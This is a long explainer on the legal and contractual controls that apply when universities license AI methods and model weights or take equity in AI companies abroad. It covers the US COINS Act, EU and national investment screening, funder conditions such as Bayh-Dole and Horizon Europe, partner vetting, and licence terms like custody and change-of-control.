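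### Endowments, joint ventures and licences paid for in shares

The COINS Act does not exempt universities. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, a US person can be any entity organised under American law, and "person" includes state governments and their agencies. Both public and private universities therefore have to comply. The definitions leave the details of some exceptions to the Treasury, so a university should check the final rule before signing any deal that will close after the rule takes effect.

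The Act applies when a university's endowment buys shares directly in a private Chinese AI company. It also applies when the endowment joins a foreign venture fund that it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to invest in such companies, and the fund then does so. If the fund is American, the fund itself has to comply.

The exceptions will cover much of what an endowment normally does. It can buy publicly traded shares and funds registered with the US securities regulator. It can also invest in a foreign fund if its commitment is small or if the fund promises by contract not to use the endowment's money for covered deals. The law firm Kirkland (2025) puts the current limit for a small commitment at $2 million. An endowment committing more should get the promise in writing before it invests.

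**Joint ventures.** The Act covers a joint venture with a person from a listed country, wherever the venture is located, if the American partner knows that it will work on a prohibited or reportable technology. The Act can apply even if the American university contributes no cash. A new company set up with a Chinese university to develop AI would fit this description.

A joint institute is a harder case because the Act does not define "joint venture". A separate legal entity with a shared board, a laboratory and plans to license AI would be at serious risk of counting as one. A joint degree in accounting would not, and an ordinary research contract that creates no shared entity probably would not either. The Act also covers developing operations or property in a listed country if the American party knows this will lead to covered AI work there, so a branch campus with an AI laboratory could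 qualify even without a Chinese partner. The Act excludes transactions completed before 18 December 2025, which protects the original agreements behind older institutes but not necessarily a later expansion.

If a university licenses a method to a Chinese AI company and takes 5% of its shares as payment, the university has acquired an equity interest, because the definition does not require it to pay in money. Depending on the company's AI, the current rules might ban the deal, require the university to report it, or do neither. The proposal would prohibit the deal if the shares were worth more than $50,000 and no exception applied. Taking an option or warrant instead would not avoid the problem, because the Act also covers contingent interests.

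A licence paid for in cash or royalties is normally outside the programme. According to the Treasury's FAQs, licensing and consulting contracts are not covered unless they meet the definition of a covered transaction or the parties use them to evade the rules. The Act exempts contracts that are secondary to a covered investment, except contracts for transferring technology or technical knowledge. A licence attached to a covered investment therefore cannot use the exemption, but this exception does not turn a separate licence into an investment.

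The Singapore company could pay in shares without triggering a ban if it has no relevant connection to a listed country. But the proposal would cover a company if its main business activities are in China or if a Chinese person can direct its management, by contract or otherwise. Rhodium Group links this change to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and received American investment. A university should therefore check where the company is registered, who controls it, and where its engineers work.

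Professors need to check their own deals too. An American professor who takes founder's shares in a Chinese AI company could be making a prohibited investment, even if the university is not involved. The current rules exempt shares that employees receive as pay, but a professor who is only a consultant should get advice before relying on this exemption. A salaried job at the same company is allowed, because the programme does not restrict where Americans work.

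The result is hard to defend as a way to protect technology. A university could license the memory-saving method to a Chinese start-up for $60,000 in cash without the outbound rules applying, but the proposal would prohibit the deal if the university took $60,000 in shares for the same code and help from the inventors. The distinction has some logic, because shares give the university a reason to keep helping the company, but a well-paid consultancy can do that too. The Act lets the Treasury, after public notice and comment, add other transactions that contribute to a listed country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The Treasury could use that power to cover some licences that come with technical help, which would restore part of what Congress dropped in 2018.

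## Screening a deal under EU investment rules

Each EU member state reviews foreign investment under its own law, and the EU has no equivalent of CFIUS. The European Commission can comment on a deal but can't block it. From 17 January 2028, a new regulation will require every member state to make foreign investors get approval before they buy into certain AI companies. Neither the current EU rules nor the new ones cover an ordinary technology licence, though at least one national law can.

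### The position until January 2028

*Regulation (EU) 2019/452* allows member states to screen foreign investment but doesn't require them to. It mentions AI only in a list of factors they "may consider" when judging a deal. A state that reviews an investment must tell the other states and the Commission, which can then send comments. They can also comment on an investment that no state is reviewing, for up to 15 months after it closes.

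All 27 EU states now have a screening law. The last, in Cyprus, took effect in April 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Until 2028, an officer needs to check the law of the country where the spinout is based, because the EU regulation adds no approval requirement of its own.

The 2019 regulation also left a gap for foreign investors who buy through a European subsidiary. Hungary had tried to stop Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian company with owners outside the EU, from buying a quarry business. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in that case that the regulation did not normally cover a buyer established in the EU. Several governments were already screening such purchases under national law, and Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* describes the uncertainty that followed the judgment. The new regulation expressly covers purchases made through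 an EU subsidiary.

### What will count as a foreign investment

Suppose a fund in Singapore wants to buy new shares in a Dutch spinout formed around the flaw-finding model. It would get 30% of the votes and a board seat. Under Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), the parties would ask:

1. Is the investor foreign? Any company organised under non-EU law is foreign, and the regulation also covers investments through an EU company that it controls. A person is foreign if they hold no EU nationality, wherever they live. The Singapore fund is foreign, but so are the University of Oxford and a Chinese professor who lives in Delft.
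2. Does the investor make capital available to the company for its business? The fund does, by paying for new shares.
3. Does the investment create a lasting and direct link that allows "effective participation in the management or control" of the company? A 30% stake with a board seat very probably does. A small holding bought purely for financial return does not.
4. Is the company an undertaking established, or about to be established, under a member state's law? The Dutch spinout is.

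The purchase is therefore a foreign investment. It needs approval before closing only if the spinout works in a field the regulation lists. One of these fields is developing, producing or selling anything on the EU's dual-use export list, so the spinout qualifies if entry 4D004 covers its model. Governments can still set their own voting thresholds, so the stake that triggers a filing will continue to vary between countries.

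The national authority will have 45 calendar days from a complete filing for its initial review. Barth, Kemp and Coleman of the law firm Linklaters note that the EU sets no deadline for the in-depth investigation that may follow. If the authority opens an in-depth investigation into a deal involving a spinout that takes part in a Horizon Europe project, it must notify every other member state and the Commission. The notification must also disclose whether the spinout has won an EU grant of €750,000 or more in the past five years.

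### Why a bare licence fails the tests

Now suppose the Singapore company licenses only the memory-saving method from a Dutch university, for $40,000. The fee pays for the code and the inventors' help, not capital for a business in the EU. The company gets no vote, board seat or other say in how the university operates. The licence therefore fails the second and third tests, however sensitive the code is.

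According to Recital 15, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles, an investor without decisive influence might still "materially impact" a company's decisions through contracts, including leverage over a supplier. A typical licensee has no such influence over a university, but it might have it over a young company. If a foreign firm lends a spinout €3 million, takes an exclusive licence to everything it makes and can veto its research plans, the firm has supplied capital and can steer the business without owning any shares.

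Without the loan, the case for calling this an investment is much weaker. The recital describes how influence can arise, but Article 2 still requires the investor to make capital available, and a recital can't override an article. In *New draft EU FDI Screening Regulation published*, which discusses the nearly final text, Freshfields expects governments to decide how to turn these ideas into workable definitions. Some may look at contracts, and others only at voting thresholds.

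When a licence accompanies a share purchase, by contrast, an authority reviewing the purchase must consider the protection of intellectual property, and the recitals mention trade secrets, databases and algorithms. The authority can also impose conditions on access to sensitive technology. A fund could therefore get its shares but lose some or all of the accompanying licence.

### Which AI companies will need approval

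Article 4(15)(c) applies to a company that "conducts research in or develops" the AI technologies in the regulation's first annex. Merely selling or using them isn't enough. The annex covers "any technology or know-how specifically related to" an AI system used for either of the following:

- general-purpose AI models, or AI systems based on them, that are "suitable for the development of space or defence application";
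- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under Article 51 of the AI Act, or AI systems based on them.

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do many different tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product.

The annex's punctuation leaves the first item ambiguous. The words about space and defence might apply only to the systems, in which case the item would include every general-purpose model. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* applies those words to the models too. This reading is better because otherwise the second item would add nothing about models.

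A&O Shearman considers the mandatory scope "reasonably narrow", but warns that its reach will depend on how member states implement it. The scope may turn out wider than the firm suggests, because a model can be suitable for defence work without being designed for it. One that writes good software and summarises long documents, for example, would be useful to any defence ministry. The second item also covers systems built on other companies' models, so read literally, it includes a spinout that develops a legal research tool on top of a rented frontier model.

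Specialised AI, by contrast, may fall outside the category. A vision system that tracks vehicles is not a general-purpose model, so a company that trains one from scratch needs approval only if it meets another test, such as having a product on the dual-use list. The current British definition covers that company because object tracking is one of the three purposes it lists.

The words "technology or know-how" could also cover companies that never train a model. A spinout that sells the memory-saving method to frontier developers might be developing know-how related to models with systemic risk. Its lawyers could argue that a method for training any neural network isn't "specifically" related to those models. That argument would be harder to make for a spinout that designs tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models. The EU rule may therefore protect safety-testing companies more consistently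 than the British and American rules do, but it applies only to investments in a company, not to licenses for its tests.

### The 10²⁵ presumption

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. This total is cumulative, so it includes later rounds of training.

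Apertus shows how much room this leaves a university. Its original training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, and the 2026 version added about 0.84 × 10²⁴:

6.74 × 10²⁴ + 0.84 × 10²⁴ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Apertus's training compute is about three-quarters of the threshold. By the usual estimate, the team could train the model on nearly 6 trillion more tokens before the presumption applied. But Apertus is well above 10²³ operations, the level at which the Commission generally treats a language-generating model as general-purpose. A company developing a similar model in the EU would therefore need approval for foreign investment if the model were suitable for defence work.

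According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. An investor can therefore ask a spinout whether it has notified the Commission and how the Commission responded.

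Under guidance on the AI Act, someone who fine-tunes another developer's model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training a typical university adapter uses a tiny fraction of that. But this guidance does not apply to the investment regulation, where the test is whether the company develops a system based on the model. A spinout could therefore have no duties as a model provider and still need approval for a foreign investor.

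The case for exempting unreleased models from screening is weak. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Taken literally, this might exempt a spinout that has trained a frontier model but not yet launched it, which is the sort of company a foreign government might want to buy. But the investment regulation is aimed at research and development, most of which happens before a launch. *Recital 97* of the AI Act also limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for instance when they are essential to a service for customers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) similarly warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act.

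The threshold may change before 2028. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵. Because the investment regulation refers to Article 51, a higher threshold would also reduce the number of companies that need approval. At 10²⁶, the presumption would not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, since their training compute was below that level, according to Kaplan's disclosure. The Commission would then have to rely on tests of such models' capabilities.

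### Universities and newly founded spinouts

The regulation doesn't define "undertaking". In EU competition law the word means any body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form. A university can therefore be an undertaking when it does paid research for industry but not when it teaches. The Commission's state aid rules treat licensing as non-economic if the university reinvests the profits in its main work. Screening authorities might use these tests, though the regulation doesn't require them to.

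The answer will rarely matter for a public university, because a foreign company can't normally buy control of one. It could matter if an investor bought a private university. It is more likely to matter for a joint institute set up as a separate company with a foreign partner on its board.

Article 4(17) of the regulation exempts "greenfield investments", which are foreign investments that establish new facilities or a new undertaking, from mandatory approval. This benefits new spinouts. For example, an American fund might want 60% of a company that will use a university's research to train general-purpose models for satellites. The fund needs approval if the university registers the company in March and the fund invests in June, but not if the fund and the professor behind the research register it together in June with the fund's money, even though the technology and the final ownership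 are the same.

The exemption makes more sense for factories than for university spinouts. A foreign carmaker that builds a plant usually brings its own technology into the country, whereas a foreign-funded spinout starts with technology from the local university. Barth and colleagues write that non-EU investors who want to avoid screening now prefer greenfield entry. They give no figures and are discussing manufacturing, so it isn't clear how often AI investors do this.

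Governments can still choose to require approval for greenfield investments despite the exemption, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff notes. Authorities must also look for circumvention, so founders who delay registering a company until the foreign money arrives may have to explain why. If the fund buys more shares a year later, the exemption no longer applies because the fund is then investing in an existing company.

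### National laws that go further

The regulation sets a minimum, and some governments already screen AI deals that it wouldn't cover. A few can also review a transfer of technology in which nobody buys shares.

| Country | AI work covered | Reach beyond share purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | AI products that can optimise their own algorithms and could automate cyber attacks, disinformation by impersonation, or certain surveillance | A separable part of a business, or all its essential operating assets |
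| France | AI research and development meant for use in listed sensitive activities, such as defence | All or part of a line of business |
| Netherlands | Not in the original 2023 list; the government consulted in 2025 on adding AI | Parts of a business that are essential to its sensitive work |
| Italy | AI technology that counts as a strategic asset | Transactions that change who owns, controls or can use the asset |

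A non-EU investor generally needs German approval to acquire 20% of the votes in an AI company on the list. The German test depends on what the product can do, not on training compute, so a model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks is an obvious candidate for the list. It would be risky to close a deal without approval even if the spinout argues that its product can't optimise itself because the model's weights stay fixed after training.

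French law is narrower in one way, because it covers AI work only if the work is meant for a sensitive use. Its usual threshold for a non-EU investor in a private company is 25% of the votes. The Dutch law applies to all buyers, including Dutch ones, and also covers managers of certain high-technology business campuses. A university with a stake in a science park operator should remember this if a buyer approaches, and should check whether the government has added AI to the list.

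The rules on assets stop a buyer from avoiding review by taking a spinout's code, contracts and staff and leaving an empty company behind. They don't normally cover a non-exclusive licence, because the spinout keeps the technology and can carry on its business.

Italy's "golden power" law goes further. A company with strategic technology may have to notify the government before it gives a non-EU party control or use of that technology, including through a licence. In 2022 the government allowed the Chinese robot maker Efort to raise its stake in the Italian company Robox from 40% to 49%, but stopped Robox from licensing its technology to Efort. The case resembles the Manchester one, except that a company owned the technology. The Italian law applies to undertakings, so it is easier to apply to a spinout than to a public university. Denmark can also review some contracts with non-EU companies,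 such as joint venture or supply agreements, if they give the foreign party control or significant influence over a Danish company in a sensitive field.

National laws will change before 2028. Mondaq's *Reform of the EU FDI Screening Regulation* reports that Germany plans to adopt the new rules early, and Freshfields thinks Spain may do the same. A&O Shearman adds that, in the fields where approval is mandatory, Germany will have to stop favoring investors from the European Free Trade Association, which includes Switzerland, and Poland will have to stop favoring investors from other rich countries in the OECD.

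### Reviews after a deal closes

The new regulation sets minimum periods in which authorities must be able to review a completed investment:

| Type of investment | How long the authority can review it |
|---|---|
| Needed approval, but the investor didn't file or filed late | At least 24 months after completion, with no EU maximum |
| Didn't need approval, but is within the national screening law | At least 15 months and at most five years after completion |
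| Outside the national screening law | No power required by the EU |

Under the final text, the second power applies only to investments within "the scope of the respective Member State's screening mechanism". If a government leaves greenfield investments out of its law, its officials may have no power to review the satellite company after the fund helps to found it. Freshfields describes the power more broadly, as applying to any foreign investment in any sector.

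If the host state hasn't notified other governments and the Commission of an investment, they can raise concerns about it for up to 15 months after completion. If the host still decides not to screen it, it may have to hold a meeting and explain its reasons in writing, but the decision remains the host's alone. An authority can order an investor to sell only if neither conditions on the investment nor other laws would deal with the risk.

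These powers work poorly when the asset is a file of model weights. Recital 27 states that an investment can give "irreversible access" to critical technology and that acting afterwards would be ineffective, so the listed fields require approval in advance. The EU rules provide neither form of review for a bare licence, so an authority that learns of one a month later has to look for a power in national law.

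Investors who don't need approval may still want certainty that nobody will reopen the deal. Freshfields points out that the regulation doesn't require governments to accept voluntary filings. Germany issues clearance certificates on request, but in some other countries the investor may have to close the deal and wait for the review period to end. The founders should ask the national authority what it offers before they agree on a closing date.

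## Checking funders' rules and partners, and writing the licence

The $40,000 licence to the Singapore company can pass every export and investment check and still break a promise the university made to a funder, so an officer should read the grant terms next. If those terms don't restrict the deal, the only controls left are the university's own check of the partner and the conditions it writes into the licence.

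### US funding conditions

Under the Bayh-Dole Act (section 204 in govinfo's *Title 35—Patents*), a university can't give a company the exclusive right to use or sell a federally funded invention in the US unless the company agrees to manufacture the resulting products "substantially in the United States". The funding agency can waive this. The requirement does more to protect American jobs than to keep American technology secret, because a foreign company can meet it by manufacturing in the US.

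The Bayh-Dole Act's US manufacturing requirement fits AI badly. It doesn't apply to non-exclusive licences or to licences that cover only sales abroad. Congress never defined "manufactured substantially in the United States", so it is unclear whether a company that uses a patented method to train a model in Singapore has manufactured anything there. If the university transfers only unpatentable code or weights, the Act doesn't apply.

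An agency can set stricter terms if it declares "exceptional circumstances". The Department of Energy (2021) did this for most of its science and energy research. Its grantees must ensure US manufacture whether or not a licence is exclusive, and the department can take over the invention if they don't. The first version also required the department's approval when a licensee changed owners. IPWatchdog's *DOE’s Misuse of Bayh-Dole’s ‘Exceptional Circumstances’ Provision* (2022), which opposes the policy, reports that the department withdrew this requirement after academic organisations fought it. A change of control must still be reported within six months. The Department of Energy (2022) also assured universities that it did not intend to review or approve licences routinely.

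These conditions do have some force where a factory is involved. GAO's *Actions Needed to Assess U.S. Manufacturing Policy* (2024), an audit for Congress, counts four settlements in which laboratories, universities or their licensees promised more than $100 million in US manufacturing. In another case, the department waived some of its requirements for a company that wanted to make a photonics product in China, but only after the company agreed to stay out of China and use its American plants for six years. Officials have time to negotiate over a factory because it takes years to move, but they wouldn't have that time with a file of model weights.

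Officials also pay less attention to software. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) examined 20 awards from ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research. For nine of them, ARPA-E had no record of a site visit, although its policy calls for two a year. Officials said they had given some projects low priority because the work was software design or purely computational. They also accepted grantees' own reports of where manufacturing took place, and told the auditors that this was normal across the government. A violation in a software project could therefore easily go unnoticed. The auditors found no hidden inventions, however, and they chose the sample by judgement, so the results don't show how common violations are.

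Two other American rules are about research partners. One, National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), dates from January 2021. Under its guidance, a university that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research funds must run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats*, a summary from the Association of American Universities, reports that in February 2026 universities were still waiting for agencies to introduce the formal certification. Several agencies already required training and standard disclosure forms. A university can meet all these requirements without checking its licensees.

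The Section 1286 list, named after a provision in the 2019 defence act, is the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions it considers a threat to research. Universities can't use Pentagon money for fundamental research with a listed institution. In January 2026 the Pentagon also banned collaboration with anyone on its separate list of Chinese military companies. Neither ban clearly covers a licence alone, because a licence is not research. A licence that comes with months of joint work in a Pentagon-funded laboratory is much riskier.

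COGR warns that if a university filed first in a country such as China for a patent on federally funded work, it must disclose the filing when the inventors apply for Pentagon funding, and may have to propose safeguards.

### Reporting foreign money

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities only to report foreign money. Licences count towards its $250,000 threshold, along with gifts and research contracts from anywhere in the university. COGR advises technology transfer offices to agree on a method for valuing shares and other non-cash payments, because a licence paid entirely in shares could pass the threshold.

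IANS's *US flags $900 million in university funding from 'countries of concern'* (2026) reports about $9 billion in foreign gifts and contracts to US universities in the year to July 2026, a tenth of it from countries that include China, Russia and North Korea. The size of a contract is a poor guide to its sensitivity, however. In the data examined in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act*, the largest Chinese contract, worth $60 million, went to UCLA, and the second largest, worth $57 million, went to the Juilliard School, which teaches music, dance and drama.

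Looking at who is paying is more useful. *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* (Schecter, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) describes records of $27.6 million that American universities received in about six months from organisations on at least one government watch list. That is well under 1% of all reported foreign funding, but one funder, a Chinese company that develops aircraft technology for the People's Liberation Army, gave more than $7 million to three leading research universities.

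The government may soon lose much of this information. In November 2026 a federal judge, Tanya Chutkan, blocked the Education Department from publishing the names of foreign funders. Quinn (2026) reports in *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities' Foreign Funders* that, in Chutkan's view, the law requires the universities in the case to report only totals by country, not funders' names. The case continues, and if her view prevails, an official will be able to see that a university received $3 million from Singapore, but not which company paid it.

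Enforcement has concentrated on late and inaccurate reports. By February 2026, the U.S. Department of Education had opened investigations of Harvard, Pennsylvania, Berkeley and Michigan in just over a year. *Two Universities, One With Ties to China, Face Scrutiny* (Noble, 2026) reports two more, of Duke and North Dakota. These cases can show that a university kept poor records, but they are weak evidence that technology leaked, because the quality of a university's reporting doesn't show whether a contract was harmful.

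The DETERRENT Act, which the department wants Congress to pass, would lower the general threshold to $50,000 and require universities to report any amount from countries of concern. The Singapore licence would still fall below the threshold.

### European and British conditions

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has a rule that suits AI better than anything in Bayh-Dole. In some calls for proposals, the funding body reserves a right to object when a grantee wants to transfer ownership of results, or license them exclusively, to an organisation in a country outside the EU that hasn't joined the programme. The right can last until four years after the project ends. It works like this:

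1. The university notifies the funding body before the deal and identifies the results and the recipient.
2. It assesses how the deal would affect EU interests, including competitiveness and security.
3. The funding body has 60 days to object or set conditions, counted from the last information it asked for.
4. The university transfers nothing in the meantime.

The university has to wait, so the funding body can act before anyone copies a file. But the rule doesn't cover non-exclusive licences. A Dutch university could need clearance to give one American company sole rights to a minor patent, but not to send a powerful model to ten companies on non-exclusive terms. The rule is backwards for model weights, since each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

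The EU Council's 2024 recommendation on research security advises governments, funders and universities to assess the risk of each international project by looking at the partner, the subject and the partner's country. It names no country as off limits. AI is one of four fields the European Commission considers most sensitive. The recommendation is not legally binding, but a national funder can turn parts of it into grant conditions.

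British universities also rely mostly on advice. Two government security bodies, the National Protective Security Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre, publish guidance called Trusted Research. They ask academics to consider who is behind a partner, what else the research could do, and whether the partner's government could force it to hand over data. The Research Collaboration Advice Team answers universities' questions about particular partners and projects but can't approve or forbid a deal. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, expects the organisations it funds to check international partners and protect their results. An individual award can set stricter terms, such as requiring the funder's consent before results leave the country, so the officer has to read the award letter.

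The table covers a hypothetical case in which each funder had paid for the memory-saving method and the university now wants to license it to the Singapore company.

| Rule | Does it bind the university? | Would it cover the $40,000 licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayh-Dole manufacturing condition | Yes | No, because the licence isn't exclusive |
| Energy Department's 2021 terms | Yes, if they are in the grant | Yes, if the method is a patentable invention |
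| NSPM-33 | Through agencies' grant terms | No |
| Section 1286 list | Yes, for Pentagon-funded research | Not unless the deal includes research with a listed institution |
| Section 117 | Yes | No, unless other deals with the company lift the total to $250,000 |
| Horizon Europe right to object | Yes, if the call includes it | No, because the licence isn't exclusive |
| 2024 Council recommendation | No | It advises a risk assessment |
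| Trusted Research and the advice team | No | They advise a partner check |
| UK Research and Innovation terms | Yes, as far as the award says so | Probably, through its expectations about partners |

### Checking the partner in order

The University of Utah's *Licensing IP to International Entities* describes a typical procedure. Before the university signs a licence with a foreign company, university or individual, its Research Security Office reviews whether export controls apply and screens the recipient against government lists. If the technology is controlled, the office may require a plan that states who can see it and how the university will protect it. The office then works with the licensing staff on disclosures and approvals. One strength is that someone other than the person who wants to close the deal also checks it.

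Utah's procedure consists mainly of list screening and begins when the recipient is foreign, so an American company with a Chinese parent might not trigger it. For a sensitive AI transfer, an officer can use Utah's steps as part of a longer check.

**Ownership** comes first, because it determines which names to search for later. The officer should ask the Singapore company for a chart of its owners, up to the people at the top, and compare it with the company register. It also helps to ask who is paying the fee. Institutions differ on how small a foreign stake they check. GAO found one US national laboratory that vets any foreign owner with more than 5% of a licensee, and another that ignores foreign owners below 50%. The 5% threshold is safer for AI, since an investor with a 10% stake and a board seat may see everything.

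Next, the officer searches **restricted lists** for the company, its owners, its directors and any engineers who will work with the inventors. Chinese and Russian names have several spellings in English, so a search should include the original script and the address. Some lists are only advisory, so a match doesn't always mean a ban.

**Military links** often don't appear on any list, but joint patents, job advertisements and government purchasing notices can show that a company sells to an army. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute publishes a free tracker of Chinese universities' defence ties. The officer should judge organisations and what they do, without considering people's ethnic origin. In January 2026 GAO recommended that five US research agencies check whether their safeguards prevent discrimination in security reviews.

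The last step is to check **end use**. The company should state in writing what it will train, on whose computers and for which customers, so that the officer can compare the answer with the inventory. A firm that has eight chips but wants a method useful mainly on 10,000 may be buying it for someone else.

If the deal includes sensitive data about people, the US Justice Department's Data Security Program also requires the university to look into the recipient's ownership and affiliations before sharing the data, and to forbid the recipient from passing it on, according to COGR.

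### How the check fails

A list search will miss a newly created shell company because its name will not be on any list. A Chinese defence supplier could, for example, set up a new firm in Singapore with a local director. A senior US energy official told GAO that a company's real owners can be hard to identify when its ownership structure is complex, runs through offshore companies or is designed to mislead. One national laboratory said it had no tools to look past the first layer of owners.

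Universities have even fewer tools for vetting licensees. GAO surveyed the heads of technology transfer at 19 American universities. All said they reviewed who owned a prospective licensee, but only two used commercial databases of company finances, and seven used software that searches the restricted lists. Some of the other 12 may have left that search to their export control office, so more than seven universities probably searched the lists. National laboratories, unlike universities, can also ask the Energy Department's counterintelligence officers to check nonpublic sources about a company, though those officers said they lacked the resources to review every licensee.

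A licensee's ownership can also change after the university checks it. Only one of the 19 universities looked into ownership again after signing, while the rest at most read what licensees reported about themselves. This is the most worrying result in the audit, because a dishonest company won't report a change and a struggling one may forget to. In the Singapore example, the Chinese purchase comes two years after the university's check, when most of these universities would not have been looking.

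The Energy Department has been slow to help. GAO recommended in 2024 that the department review universities' licensing practices and give them guidance on foreign ownership. GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open in October 2026, with no update from the department since April 2025. In a January 2026 audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department's own research security office had not formally documented its training requirements or how it coordinates reviews with its partners.

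### What a battery licence shows about contract terms

The best-documented failure of a licence involves battery technology from a national laboratory. In 2012 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory licensed a new energy-storage liquid to a small American start-up, which ran into technical and financial trouble. In 2017 the start-up gave a sublicence to a Chinese company, which may then have made the batteries in China. The start-up also pledged the licence as security for a loan, and a Dutch company eventually bought its assets. The laboratory ended the licence in 2022.

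An official review found that everyone had complied with the manufacturing laws. The laboratory had demanded more US manufacturing than the law required, but it had not tracked the licence properly, and the contract didn't forbid using the licence as security. The case shows how technology can reach another country through a series of lawful steps, each taken by a company short of money, as AI start-ups can also be.

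GAO then examined the standard exclusive licences of 13 universities to see how well they covered such events. The last column of this table shows how the same terms would apply to a licensee that already has a model's weights.

| What the licensee does | Universities with a strong term | Universities with no term | What a strong term can't do about weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes under new owners | 4 | 8 | Remove the files from the company they bought |
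| Transfers the licence to another company | 4 | 0 | Stop the other company from keeping a copy |
| Grants a sublicence | 1 | 0 | Recover copies from the sublicensee |
| Goes bankrupt | 10 | 3 | Guarantee that nobody copies its servers before a sale |
| Pledges the licence for a loan | 4 | 7 | Keep a lender from seizing the computers |

The remaining universities had weaker terms. Only one of the 13 university templates limited dealings with foreign organisations, compared with six of 13 at the national laboratories. Six more universities refused to show GAO their templates. Negotiators may add terms that a template lacks, but GAO thinks this is uncommon because most changes during negotiation favour the licensee.

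### Terms that limit what the recipient may do

A **field-of-use** term restricts the licensee to a stated purpose. For example, the university could license the flaw-finding model only for testing the company's own software. This works well for a patented sensor, because a competitor can buy the finished product and take it apart to see what is inside. It works badly for weights, because the same file can be used to attack a stranger's network as easily as to test the owner's, and the university may never see the result. It is better to narrow the item itself, for example by training a smaller model that finds flaws but can't write working attacks.

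The licensee should need the university's written consent for each company it sublicenses to, and each of those companies should accept the same limits. A contract binds only those who sign it, so if the weights reach a company with no contract, the university would have to rely on copyright or trade secret law. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, since no person writes them. The licence should therefore call the weights confidential and require the licensee to store them securely, which strengthens a claim that they are a trade secret.

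A **change-of-control** term can give the university a veto that no government has over the Singapore company's later sale. The term should cover the sale of a parent company as well as of the licensee, state the percentage of ownership that counts as control, and require notice before the sale closes. The Energy Department's terms refer to a change of ownership "amounting to a controlling interest", which more than half of the laboratory contractors that GAO asked found unclear. Notice six months after a sale is also too late for a file that takes 19 minutes to copy. A veto still has some value for the memory-saving method, because the university can stop the inventors from helping the new owner. For weights already on the company's servers, it mostly gives the university grounds to sue.

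**Termination** has the same weakness. It ends the company's right to use the technology and receive updates and support, and a court can order the company to stop using it. But a company that trains models privately in a country where the university can't enforce a judgment has little reason to obey, unlike one that sells openly in Britain or the US. Bankruptcy makes termination harder, because American and British law can prevent a contract from ending merely because a company is insolvent. Universities have some protection when they license US patents, since those licences usually can't pass to a new company without the patent owner's consent.

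**Audit** terms let the university inspect records and computers. An inspector can prove a breach by finding a forbidden copy, but neither a search that finds nothing nor the company's signed certificate of deletion proves that no copy exists. Before delivery, the university can also train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, so that a stolen copy can be recognised later. Further training may erase this mark, and the university can check only models it can query.

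### Keeping the weights

Custody, meaning who holds the model, is the only licence term that deals directly with copying. If the university keeps the model on its own computers, the contract can name the permitted users, limit queries, require logs and forbid distillation. The query limit also slows distillation, and the logs make it easier to notice. If the company changes hands, the university can switch off access that day.

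Hosting a model costs the university money. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB of weights, so it needs at least two chips with 80 GB of memory each, half the number a typical academic can use at one time. Rounding each weight to half a byte would let the model run on one chip. The university also has to keep the service secure and working, which few research groups want to do for a $40,000 fee. The company may also object, because its private software would pass through the university's computers.

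A compromise is for the university to put the model on a locked machine at the company's site and control the machine remotely. This protects the company's data and prevents casual copying, but a determined engineer with physical access could still copy the model. The university should decide on the arrangement before sending a test copy, because the test copy contains the same weights as the licensed one, and evaluation agreements are often shorter and looser than licences.

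The university can't control the memory-saving method by keeping custody of it, because the company needs the method on its own computers to train its own models. Once the company's engineers understand the idea, they can also rewrite the code. The university can at most hold back what the company doesn't need, such as unpublished improvements, and provide the inventors' help in stages as the company shows what it is using the method for.

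### Using the university's shares

A university that owns part of a spinout might expect its shares to give it a say over a foreign sale. They rarely do. A British government review in 2023 recommended that universities take 10% or less of spinouts in fields such as software. If the company then raises money three times and issues new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged total each time, the university's 10% falls to about 5%:

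10% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 5.1%

A shareholder needs more than 25% of the votes to block a British company's most important resolutions. Many shareholder agreements contain a "drag-along" clause, which lets the majority force the other shareholders to join a sale.

A university can ask for rights that don't depend on the size of its stake, such as regular information about new investors, an observer's seat at board meetings, or a veto over moving the technology abroad. Information rights are easy for the company to grant and would fix part of the problem GAO found, since the university would hear about a new owner before the deal closed. Investors resist vetoes because a veto can lower the price of the company. The university also profits from a high price and may need the money, which could make its officials reluctant to use a veto.

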